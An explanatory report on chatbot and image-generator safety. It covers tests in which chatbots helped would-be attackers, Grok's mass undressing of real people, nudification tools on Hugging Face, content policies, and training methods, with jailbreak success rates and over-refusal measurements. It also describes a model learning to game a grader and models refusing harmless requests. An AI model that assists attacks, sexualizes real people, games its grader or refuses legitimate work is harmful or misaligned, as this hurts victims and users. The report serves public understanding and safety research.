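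ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. The company told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive. This delay does not explain every missing alert, because some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. It also does not explain the missing hotlines, which depended on what ChatGPT wrote.

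The comparison has other weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, and the institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

### Tests with would-be attackers

CCDH and CNN published their test of ten chatbots on March 11, 2026. The researchers used accounts for 13-year-old boys and 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They signaled an interest in violence, then asked about places to target and weapons to use. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports more than 700 replies in total.

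On average, the chatbots assisted about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. The results varied widely.

| Chatbot | Replies to the would-be attacker |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% |
| ChatGPT | Assisted in 61%; occasionally discouraged violence |
| DeepSeek | Assisted in more than half; occasionally discouraged violence |
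| Character.AI | Assisted in more than half; encouraged violence in seven cases |
| Gemini, Copilot, Replika | Assisted in more than half |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in 54% |
| Claude | Refused in 68%; discouraged violence in 76% |

Even the two most cautious chatbots did not always refuse. Claude discouraged violence more often than it refused, so at least 8% of its replies advised against an attack without refusing the request. Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven cases, including one in which it suggested physically assaulting a politician. CCDH found no explicit encouragement from the other nine chatbots, although most of them gave practical help.

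The replies counted as "assisted" vary widely in how useful they would be to an attacker. For example, ChatGPT's campus maps of a high school are harmful mainly because the user had shown an interest in school violence. The test is therefore better evidence that chatbots fail to connect a stated intention with a later question than that they make attacks much easier. Gizmodo also described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigor.

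OpenAI called the test's methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since improved how its model detects and refuses violent requests. Google replied that the test had used an older model that no longer ran Gemini and that some of the replies had been appropriate. Meta said it had fixed the issue and was improving its AI's ability to recognize intent when individual prompts look harmless. The percentages are for products from late 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models.

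### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT guided him on methods of suicide and offered to help him write a note to them, according to a summary published by Patient Safety Learning.

OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, arguing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use. The two accounts can both be true, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline many times over several months and still give dangerous replies in between.

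Many similar suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before adding four more in October 2026. California courts have coordinated many of the earlier complaints in a single proceeding, No. 5431. Rulings there may affect how judges treat the questions in the Raine case, including whether a company is liable for what its chatbot writes to a suicidal user.

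### The suit by eight states

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately, each in its own courts, though news reports often describe a joint suit. The states coordinated their complaints, which share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say the chatbot has coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, given dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia. Bernard and Hendrix compare the claims to those the states brought against Meta over social media, since in both the states accuse a company of manipulating users to keep them engaged and collecting children's data without proper consent. The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose civil penalties and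 damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and that no system can be perfect. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it. Those figures describe typical use and provide little information about the small number of teenagers in danger.

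Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that all of the incidents in the complaints may predate the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous. The institute's results support the states' position on crisis referrals but not on instructions, which ChatGPT generally withheld. The suits are at an early stage, and the states have yet to prove their allegations at trial.

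### Causation and evidence of help

A transcript can show what a chatbot wrote and when, but not what the person would have done without it. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, so heavy use before a death could be a symptom, a cause or both. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and some of them would take their own lives in any given week even if it had no effect on anyone. Lawsuits also reveal the conversations that ended worst, so they are a poor guide to how often chatbots do harm.

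A transcript is stronger evidence that a chatbot contributed to harm if the person wrote that they were hesitating, the chatbot urged them on, and they acted soon afterward. It is also stronger if the chatbot gave a specific instruction that the person had not known before and then followed. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm; it need not have been the only cause.

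The states may have an easier task, because they can try to show that OpenAI misled consumers and don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Suits over violence against other people also raise the question of what the company could have foreseen. In a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

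The Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 tests produced good replies as well as dangerous ones. Clinicians who reviewed the results judged much of the content of ChatGPT's crisis replies sound. In response to a series of prompts about an eating disorder, the chatbot refused to set a minimum calorie figure or help a 13-year-old hide her behavior from her mother. It recognized several signs of physical danger and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and see a pediatrician.

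A test with invented users cannot show whether a real teenager would have followed that advice and received treatment sooner. To find out, researchers would have to follow real users over time and compare them with similar people who used a different chatbot or none. A randomized trial would give the clearest answer, but researchers could not ethically assign people at risk of suicide to a chatbot they expected to be less safe.

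## How image generators produce sexual abuse imagery

An image generator can produce a fake nude simply by following an instruction, using the same abilities it needs to make harmless pictures. A chatbot, by contrast, may give dangerous advice because it misreads a conversation.

### From text or a photograph to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing random specks, called noise, from existing ones. During training, software adds noise to a huge number of captioned pictures, the model predicts that noise, and the software adjusts the model's weights to reduce its errors. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until it produces a new picture.

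The prompt steers this process through a text encoder, a network that has learned how words relate to images. The encoder turns the prompt into numbers that the model uses at every step. Many systems make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Some newer generators instead build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence, but they also depend on learned links between words and visual features.

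To edit a photograph, the model takes in both the photograph and the request. It generally keeps whatever the request doesn't change, such as the face, the pose and the room, and generates the rest to match. In a fake nude, the model generates a plausible body from patterns in pictures of other people, so the image reveals nothing about the person's actual body. The picture can still convince a classmate or an employer because the face is real.

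### Why removing illegal images is not enough

An image generator can combine things that never appeared together in its training images. It can draw an octopus playing a cello after training on some pictures of octopuses and others of cellos. In the same way, a model trained on family photographs of children and on adult pornography may be able to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even if nobody was abused in any of those pictures.

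Removing illegal images from training data still keeps a model from learning directly from records of abuse, and it stops the people who build and share datasets from distributing those records. To also limit a model's ability to combine what it learns from legal images, a developer would have to remove some legal material, such as adult sexual content. But Leonie Oehmig, a researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, told WIRED that many image models learned from sexual images on the internet and can create explicit content unless they have safeguards. Leaving out nudity also makes a model less useful for art and medicine, and anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can train it on what the developer left out.

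The best-known case of illegal training data is LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion links to captioned web images, released in 2022 by the German nonprofit LAION. Developers trained several image generators on all or part of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding more than 3,200 entries that probably pointed to CSAM, and outside checks confirmed about 1,000 of them. Thiel relied largely on comparing the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, so the search was likely to miss images that no child-protection group had recorded.

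LAION withdrew the dataset the same month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organizations and Stanford. The new version helps anyone who trains a model on it, but it did not change models already trained on the old one or remove copies that people had saved.

The suspected entries made up less than one in a million of the dataset's entries. That is far too many for a dataset anyone could download, but it is hard to tell how much they contributed to what any model could generate. A simpler explanation for most of the ability is that models combine what they learn from ordinary pictures of children and legal pictures of naked adults, since the web has many of both.

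Some developers have since made voluntary commitments about their data. *Three-Month Progress Report #3* (2025), from the US child-safety nonprofit Thorn, tracks some of these, the first of which is to source training data responsibly and guard it against CSAM. Progress has been uneven. Metaphysic, one of the companies, had no gaps on four points and some progress on three, had not started on another, and told Thorn it had nothing to add since its previous report.

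### Who controls the safeguards

A capable model can usually produce sexual abuse imagery, so whether it does depends heavily on who runs it and whether they want to prevent it. People get abusive images from general chatbots, nudification services, and altered open-weight models.

| Source of the images | Who controls the safeguards | How others can limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **General chatbot with image editing** | The company that runs it | Press the company to change the feature, which it can do for every user at once |
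| **Dedicated nudification service** | An operator who profits from the abuse | Cut off its payments, advertising or web hosting, or prosecute |
| **Altered open-weight model** | Whoever runs the copy | Remove it from public hosting sites, although existing copies keep working |

The companies that run general chatbots have the most users and the most to lose from a scandal. OpenAI and Google block prompts for images of a person naked or in a sexual act, though users can sometimes get around the block (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). A company that runs its model on its own servers can also see misuse and respond to it within hours.

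Dedicated services have no such interest. Many state their purpose openly, and most of the popular ones advertise themselves specifically for use on pictures of women. Oehmig described others that look harmless but let users undress people or swap faces. Appeals to these operators are unlikely to work, so pressure has to come from the businesses they rely on. Fortune (2023) reported that TikTok had blocked searches for a word associated with the services. More recently, US officials have seized websites that host sexual deepfakes, according to WIRED.

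People often alter an open-weight model by training it further on pictures of one person, so that it can reproduce that person's likeness in any scene. They then share the altered version. The Oxford Internet Institute analyzed 35,000 of these deepfake models on public hosting sites. One host has since promised to remove every model in the study, as part of a wider ban on deepfakes of identifiable people.

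Removing the models from one site may only move them to another. When one host banned them under pressure from payment processors, its users organized to save them before they disappeared. 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open AI models. The ban still made the models harder to find for people who weren't part of that effort, which matters if many users act on impulse.

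### Grok in early 2026

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also runs inside his social network, X. On December 29, 2025, X introduced a feature that let users alter real photographs with Grok. According to The Independent, users could remove people's clothes, put them in bikinis and pose them in sexual positions. Grok posted many of the results publicly on X, where the person in the picture, friends and strangers could see them.

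Public posting also allowed outsiders to count the images, which is seldom possible with a private app. Two groups published estimates in January.

| | The New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| **Images examined** | 525,000 that Grok posted from January 1 to 7 | A random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million |
| **Method** | Two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual images, with people checking a selection | Analysis with AI assistance |
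| **What it counted** | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of men, women and children |
| **Estimate** | At least 1.8 million in nine days | About 3 million in 11 days, including more than 23,000 of children |

The New York Times (2026) described both methods. The totals differ partly because the campaign group CCDH covered two more days and included men and children. The newspaper also interpreted its results cautiously, as heise online's *Analyses* explains. Even the lower figure is roughly two-fifths of everything Grok posted in that period.

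CCDH's main estimate has little sampling error. It found 12,995 sexualized images in its sample, or 65%, and multiplied that share by the total number of images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at about 190 a minute. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. With sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about who looked like a child would add to the uncertainty.

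Neither figure is a count of non-consensual intimate images. CCDH's definition of "sexualized" included people in underwear or swimwear, and the group did not assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Some users edited pictures of themselves, and some images may show people who don't exist. The estimates are strong evidence that Grok produced an enormous number of sexual images, but the number of victims is unknown.

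On January 9 the company limited the feature to paying users. This probably reduced the number of images and made users easier to trace, but subscribers could still undress people in images. On January 14 it added technical barriers, banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. Because the block depends on the user's location, it doesn't protect a woman in a country that bans such images from a user in a country that allows them.

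The January 14 changes also applied to X, but Engadget reported about a week later that the separate Grok app still undressed real people in images.

Governments acted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, and the European Commission opened one on January 26. In the United States, 37 state attorneys general had taken some form of action against xAI by February, according to a WIRED count that Biometric Update cited. Thirty-five had signed an open letter demanding stronger measures against non-consensual content, and the attorneys general of Florida and California said they had acted separately.

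Neither an open letter nor an investigation establishes that a company broke the law. The episode had a clearer effect on legislation. Köver writes that it drew more public attention to sexual deepfakes than any of the small nudification services had. An EU ban that took effect on December 2, 2026 covers dedicated nudification services as well as general chatbots that lack adequate safeguards.

### Image-editing tools on Hugging Face

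xAI ran Grok and could change it for everyone. On Hugging Face, responsibility is more divided. The site's "Spaces" let people use an AI model through a web page without downloading anything. One party may have built the model and another the Space, while Hugging Face provides the site that hosts it.

In summer 2026, the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest on June 25, to see whether any had added safeguards. Its researchers gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, so that no real person would be affected, and asked for a partly nude version in plain words, without a jailbreak. *Unmoderated by Design* (AI Forensics, 2026) reports that seven of the nine top models complied.

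Nine models are a small sample, and one request to each cannot show how often a model would refuse. But working safeguards should have blocked such a direct request, and most of these models evidently had none that applied. They were advertised as general image editors, not as nudification tools.

The group also reviewed nearly 500 Spaces. Only 3% showed any evidence of checking their output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted, according to a letter by US Senator Margaret Hassan (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

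To learn what users wanted, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces, not labeled as adult tools, that collected requests but never produced a picture. In one week they received 1,081 requests, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026). Of these, 73% (about 790) were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor.

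These percentages count requests rather than users. Because the Spaces returned nothing, some users may have tried several times, and a few persistent ones could have raised the sexual share. Users who wanted ordinary edits may also have gone to better-known tools. The results show that a general-purpose tool without safeguards can attract hundreds of abusive requests in a week without advertising for them, but given these limits, they don't show that most people who edit pictures with AI want fake nudes.

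Hugging Face's policies forbid sexual content involving minors and sexual deepfakes made without explicit consent. The company did not answer WIRED's questions before the article appeared on July 28. Some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, though this may be unrelated. Hugging Face later acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image-editing tools had adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. According to Hassan's letter, the company also said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

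Paul Bouchaud, a lead researcher on the study, had told WIRED the opposite, that the company could "easily filter" what goes in and out. Part of the disagreement may be about what to check. Spaces run many kinds of software, so inspecting every request inside all of them could be difficult. Testing each tool before or after it goes online is less work. On August 5, AI Forensics announced a prototype that automatically tested Spaces to find those that could generate non-consensual intimate imagery. It would miss a tool that produced such imagery only after the test, but it weakens the argument that a host can do nothing until somebody complains.

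In response to the study, Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain by August 20 how it reviews Spaces, how many it had removed, and what had prevented it from filtering. France's High Commissioner for Children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

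### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, looks for CSAM online and works with internet companies to remove it. Its analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). News reports describe this as a 40% increase, but that understates the change because it compares six months with twelve. The monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high as in 2025.

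Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex. Most of the children appeared to be between 7 and 13, but some were under two, according to IWF (2026). The totals cover only still images and omit video, which is also increasing noticeably, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

The charity also helps run a service through which British children can report sexual images of themselves and ask for their removal. By the time the half-year figures came out in October, it had received 420 reports in which children believed someone had faked or altered the picture, compared with 397 in all of 2025. IWF's August notice *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* called such imagery an increasingly prominent threat. These reports concern real children who know about the images,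 and a count of pictures found online may miss them.

Neither series measures how much of this material exists or how many people make it. BRF's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* (2026) describes the 6,310 as images that the charity examined, so the number depends on where analysts look, how many analysts there are and what the public reports. One large collection on a single forum could raise it sharply. Analysts can't see pictures on a home computer or in most private chats, and they may record a very realistic fake as a photograph. The number of reports from children depends on how many children know about the service and are willing to use it.

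A rising count could reflect more images, better searching or both. An increase in images seems the most likely main cause, because the generators have improved and spread, and both series rose. But these figures don't show how fast production is growing.

CCDH estimated that Grok produced more than 23,000 sexualized images of children in 11 days, about five times the number of AI-generated images that the charity identified in all of 2025. The charity counts only images that its analysts have seen and that meet the legal definition of CSAM, while CCDH used a looser standard and extrapolated from a sample. Both numbers could be accurate, but they can't be usefully compared.

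### Harm to the people depicted

A fake nude can hurt someone even if every viewer knows it is fake. It presents the person as a sexual object to people they know, and the person cannot control who sees it next. If viewers think it is real, the person has to deny something that looks like a photograph. WIRED reports that men often use such images to blackmail, harass and harm women and girls.

The targets are mostly private individuals. The requests that AI Forensics collected appeared to concern regular people far more than public figures, and earlier leaks from image generators showed users making explicit pictures of people they knew. A student whose classmates are passing around a picture has to go to school with them the next day, without the lawyers or the public audience for a denial that a celebrity may have.

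The abuse also goes beyond nudity. Silvia Semenzin, a senior researcher at the nonprofit, told WIRED that some cases could involve removing a Muslim woman's hijab. The resulting image might expose only her hair, so a nudity filter would not block it. Whether an image is intimate depends partly on the person in it, and automated systems usually lack information about that person.

Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Fortune in 2023 that many victims never find out about the images, and that those who do may struggle to pay for a lawsuit or get the police to investigate. Laws have changed a good deal since then, but victims still can't use them until they discover the images. They may also be affected by an image they don't know about, for example if an employer sees it and says nothing.

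Trusting the person who has a photograph offers little protection. In November 2023, a court sentenced a child psychiatrist in North Carolina to 40 years in prison for crimes that included using undressing apps on photographs of patients. The charity and the UK's National Crime Agency now advise parents to make children's social media accounts private or share photographs only with close friends. This makes pictures harder for strangers to collect, but it does less to stop a classmate, a relative or a doctor. It also means families give up part of ordinary life online because other people might misuse their pictures.

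### Harm to investigations and to other children

When police find an image of an abused child, they try to work out who and where the child is. They may study the face, a school uniform, the furniture or the view from a window, and compare the picture with others from the same source. An image generator can invent all of these clues. Investigators may then spend days searching for a child who doesn't exist, a diversion of resources that NIST warned about. They may also set aside a picture of a real victim because it looks synthetic.

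Altered photographs are especially confusing because the face may belong to a real child who was never in the room shown and has not been physically abused. That child still needs help, but the help is different and less urgent than for a child living with an abuser. Until investigators know which case they have, they must treat it as the more serious one. As the number of images grows, investigators also spend more hours looking at depictions of abuse, which is distressing whether or not the children are real.

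Wholly synthetic images can also harm children who do not appear in them. Some offenders train models on pictures of past victims, and the resulting images draw on the victims' abuse even when no face is recognizable. An adult can show synthetic images to a child to make abuse seem normal. And when fakes are common, someone who owns real abuse images can more easily claim that no child was involved.

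One counterargument is that synthetic images might replace real ones and so spare some children. Research has not settled whether viewing such images makes a person more or less likely to abuse a child. The argument holds only if viewers are satisfied with images of children who don't exist. AI Forensics collected requests about minors from people using a tool for editing existing pictures, which suggests that some viewers are not.

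## Content policies and how models are trained to follow them

AI companies write usage policies for their customers and behavior policies for their models. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a product, and the company can suspend anyone who breaks it. A behavior policy describes how the model should respond, and developers use it in training. The two can differ, so a customer may be allowed to request something the model is supposed to decline.

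### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, forbid customers from using its services for threats, violence, terrorism or weapons. They also forbid promoting suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and making non-consensual intimate content. The ban on CSAM applies whether or not AI generated any part of it. Extra rules for users under 18 cover sexual or violent role-play, as well as milder harms such as shaming their appearance or promoting unhealthy diets.

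The rule on real people bars customers from using someone's photorealistic image or voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity." This covers a convincing fake photograph of a politician, but probably not an obvious cartoon.

The policies do not ban erotica for adults. They list no exceptions for fiction, history or self-defense, so a novelist cannot tell from the policies whether a murder scene is acceptable. They also prohibit "unsolicited safety testing," which, read literally, would cover outside tests like CCDH's.

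Anthropic, Google and xAI have published similar bans on exploiting children and promoting serious harm, but they differ on sexual content involving adults. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibited sexually explicit content altogether, including erotic role-play. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. xAI's policy of January 2025 was the most permissive, prohibiting the sexualization of children and pornographic depictions of real people but not erotica about fictional adults. The companies may have revised these policies since. A published rule is also weak evidence of what a product will do, since xAI's rule on real people was already in place when Grok began undressing them in photographs a year after the January 2025 policy.

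### Absolute bans and rules that depend on context

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives much more detail on how a model should answer. Its October 27, 2025 version sorts forbidden content by how many exceptions the spec allows. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi summarized this scheme from an earlier version.

| Type of content | Examples | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Sexual content involving minors | None, even for translating text the user supplies |
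| **Restricted** | Detailed instructions for dangerous or illegal acts; private personal data | Translating, summarizing or otherwise transforming text the user supplies |
| **Sensitive** | Erotica, extreme gore | Scientific, historical, news, artistic and similar contexts; transforming the user's text |

A medical question about intercourse should get a plain answer, and OpenAI counts a refusal as an error. Quoting extremist propaganda is acceptable in a history lesson if the reply identifies it as propaganda and explains why it is harmful. But no educational or historical purpose justifies giving a drug recipe. A chemistry teacher who asks for one should get a general overview of the drug and its dangers, without quantities or temperatures.

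The exception for transforming text is based on the idea that a user who already has the material gains little from a translation. The model must not fill in missing steps or correct mistakes in the material.

Self-defense falls under more general rules. If a user is frightened by someone lingering outside their home, the model should give practical steps, starting with calling emergency services. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the model should give neutral facts and leave out detailed instructions.

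Stated intent can change the answer to an otherwise harmless question. One of OpenAI's examples is a geometry problem about the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should solve it for someone who only mentions the bomb, but not for someone who says they want to build one. The model should never ask users what they intend to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a malicious user could lie and an innocent one might feel accused.

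The rules on self-harm require the model to withhold instructions and also to respond supportively, even when the signs of danger are indirect. The model should not change the subject or end the conversation. If a user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts, it should acknowledge the distress without confirming the belief.

Each rule also has a level of authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules in a conversation. These include the bans on encouraging self-harm and praising violent extremism. The rule on erotica and gore is one level lower, at "system," so OpenAI can change it for a particular product or age group, but outside developers and users cannot.

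OpenAI has since tightened the rules for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a December 2025 update required the model to refuse immersive role-play involving self-harm, sex or violence with users aged 13 to 17, and to refuse to help them conceal harm. OpenAI said it put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals when they conflict. A violent scene that an adult may request as fiction can therefore be off limits to a 15-year-old. An August 2026 update clarified what kinds of relationship a chatbot may simulate with a teenager.

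### From a written rule to a habit

A published rule changes a model's weights only through training. Developers use the rule to create example replies for the model to imitate and to score the replies it writes itself. Reinforcement learning then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

The graders can be people or other models. People may notice a harm that the policy's writers overlooked, but they are slow and often disagree, and the work exposes them to disturbing material. A grader model can check millions of replies against the policy text, but it can also pass its mistakes on to the model in training, which may learn to score well without serving the purpose of the rule. For example, if the grader gives credit for any mention of a hotline, the model may mention one in every sad conversation and never ask whether the user is safe.

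A newer method, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about the policy before it answers. OpenAI introduced it in 2024 for its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before a final reply. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, reproduced the procedure on a small scale. They gave a model harmful requests, each with the rules for that type of harm, and had it reason through the rules before answering. They used GPT-4o to filter out poor examples, then trained the model on the requests, reasoning and answers from the remaining 500. They left out the rules so that the model would learn to apply them without having them in the prompt.

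Reasoning may help a model handle unusually worded requests, because it can work out what a request is for before responding. But the model can still reach the wrong conclusion or fail to act on the right one. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 *Model Spec* that its released models did not yet fully follow the spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests the company published in March 2026 to measure how closely its models follow it.

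### From refusal to safe completion

Older safety training taught a model to judge the request and then either answer in full or refuse. This works for an openly malicious request but poorly for one that could come from a chemistry student or a bomber, because a model that guesses wrong may give the bomber every detail or refuse the student any help.

Safe completion focuses less on the user's intent and more on the content of the reply. If a user asks for a pamphlet recruiting young people to the Islamic State, for example, the model should decline to write one but can explain how such pamphlets work and how families can recognize the warning signs. OpenAI made this the standard style in its *Model Spec* in September 2025.

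Researchers at OpenAI had tested safe completion in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, published in August 2025 when GPT-5 came out. During reinforcement learning, they multiplied a score for helpfulness by a score for safety, so that an unsafe reply earned little or no reward however helpful it was. They compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, and also ran a controlled experiment on two models that differed in their safety training. Safe completion made replies more helpful and improved safety, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The new models' remaining safety failures were less severe.

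The controlled experiment is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differed in many other ways. Both comparisons come from the company that designed the method and the policy used for scoring.

Judging the reply alone can miss harm that depends on who is asking. In CCDH's test, ChatGPT gave school maps to a user posing as a would-be attacker, and a grader that saw only the maps would find nothing wrong with them. OpenAI therefore has a separate rule that the model must refuse once a user reveals a criminal purpose, even if it would give the same information to someone else. The model breaks this rule if it says it won't help with a bomb but still calculates the volume the user asked for.

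### Over-refusal

Strict training also leads to over-refusal, which can hurt users as well as waste their time. For example, someone who has survived an assault may want help describing it to the police, and a refusal may suggest that their request was shameful.

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look like harmful ones. The best-known set, XSTest, has 250 of these, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program. It also has 200 unsafe requests, because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. Jin and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. A model may refuse this request because of the verb.

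One study used XSTest to find out whether long lists of rules cause over-refusal. In one experiment, three models received no further training, but their prompts included either a detailed policy or a short principle with illustrative cases. The detailed policy made all three models less helpful on harmless requests. It made Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, harder to jailbreak, but made LLaMA-3-8B much easier to jailbreak. PAIR, an automated jailbreak, succeeded against LLaMA 44% of the time with no added text, 78% with the detailed policy and 72% with the principle and cases.

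Jin and colleagues then trained two of the models in several ways, each with about 500 harmful requests. Their own method, CADA, uses reinforcement learning. The model loses a point for complying with a harmful request, gets nothing for a bare refusal and gains a point for refusing after writing out some reasoning. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the original model. The table shows how often PAIR and a second automated jailbreak, PAP, succeeded on a benchmark of harmful requests.

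| Training | LLaMA-3-8B, PAIR | LLaMA-3-8B, PAP | Deepthought-8B, PAIR | Deepthought-8B, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None added** | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| **Bare refusals** | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| **Reasoning from detailed rules** | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
| **Reasoning from cases** | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |
| **CADA** | 20% | 8% | 76% | 23% |

Cases worked better than detailed rules in every column of the table, and CADA improved on both. But bare refusals protected Deepthought far better than CADA did, a result the paper's final comparison omits. They also made the model much less helpful, because it began refusing harmless requests indiscriminately.

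CADA slightly reduced over-refusal, although safety training is usually expected to increase it. The share of harmless XSTest requests that the models answered rose from 88.0% to 89.1% for LLaMA and from 88.8% to 91.2% for Deepthought. Out of 250 requests, those gains amount to about three and six more answers, respectively. Training on cases without reinforcement learning lowered the share to 85.2% for LLaMA and 86.6% for Deepthought.

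The study supports using examples alongside rules, at least for small models. It is weaker evidence against OpenAI's version of deliberative alignment, which uses much larger models and more data. CADA rewards only refusals, so it doesn't teach the partial help that safe completion is meant to produce. A model could also pass XSTest by learning that the word "kill" is often harmless, yet still refuse to answer a teenager's embarrassing question about sex.

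### The dispute over erotica for adults

Sexual writing about invented adults is legal in many countries, and it doesn't harm a real person the way a fake nude does. OpenAI said in its *Model Spec* that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since 2024. The company was exploring how to allow erotica for adults while still forbidding sexual deepfakes.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced "erotica for verified adults," starting that December. He answered critics by arguing that OpenAI is not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The company later moved the launch to early 2026, then delayed it again. In Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, a spokesperson explained that improvements to intelligence and personality had taken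 priority.

In late March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarizes the reasons. Engineers struggled to get explicit writing from models they had trained to avoid it. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. Some investors saw little profit in the feature and a large risk to the company's reputation, and some employees doubted that it fit OpenAI's mission.

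OpenAI's well-being advisory board had unanimously opposed "Adult Mode," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Its members worried that users would become emotionally dependent, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach." OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over users' deaths.

Age checks were another obstacle. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of asking everyone for identification. The Decoder reports that the system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, while The Next Web gives an overall error rate of about 10%. With 100 million underage users a week, a 12% error rate would let through about 12 million, though not all would look for erotica. A stricter cutoff would catch more minors but also lock out more adults. Checking identity documents would be more accurate, but adults would have to link their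 identity to their sexual interests.

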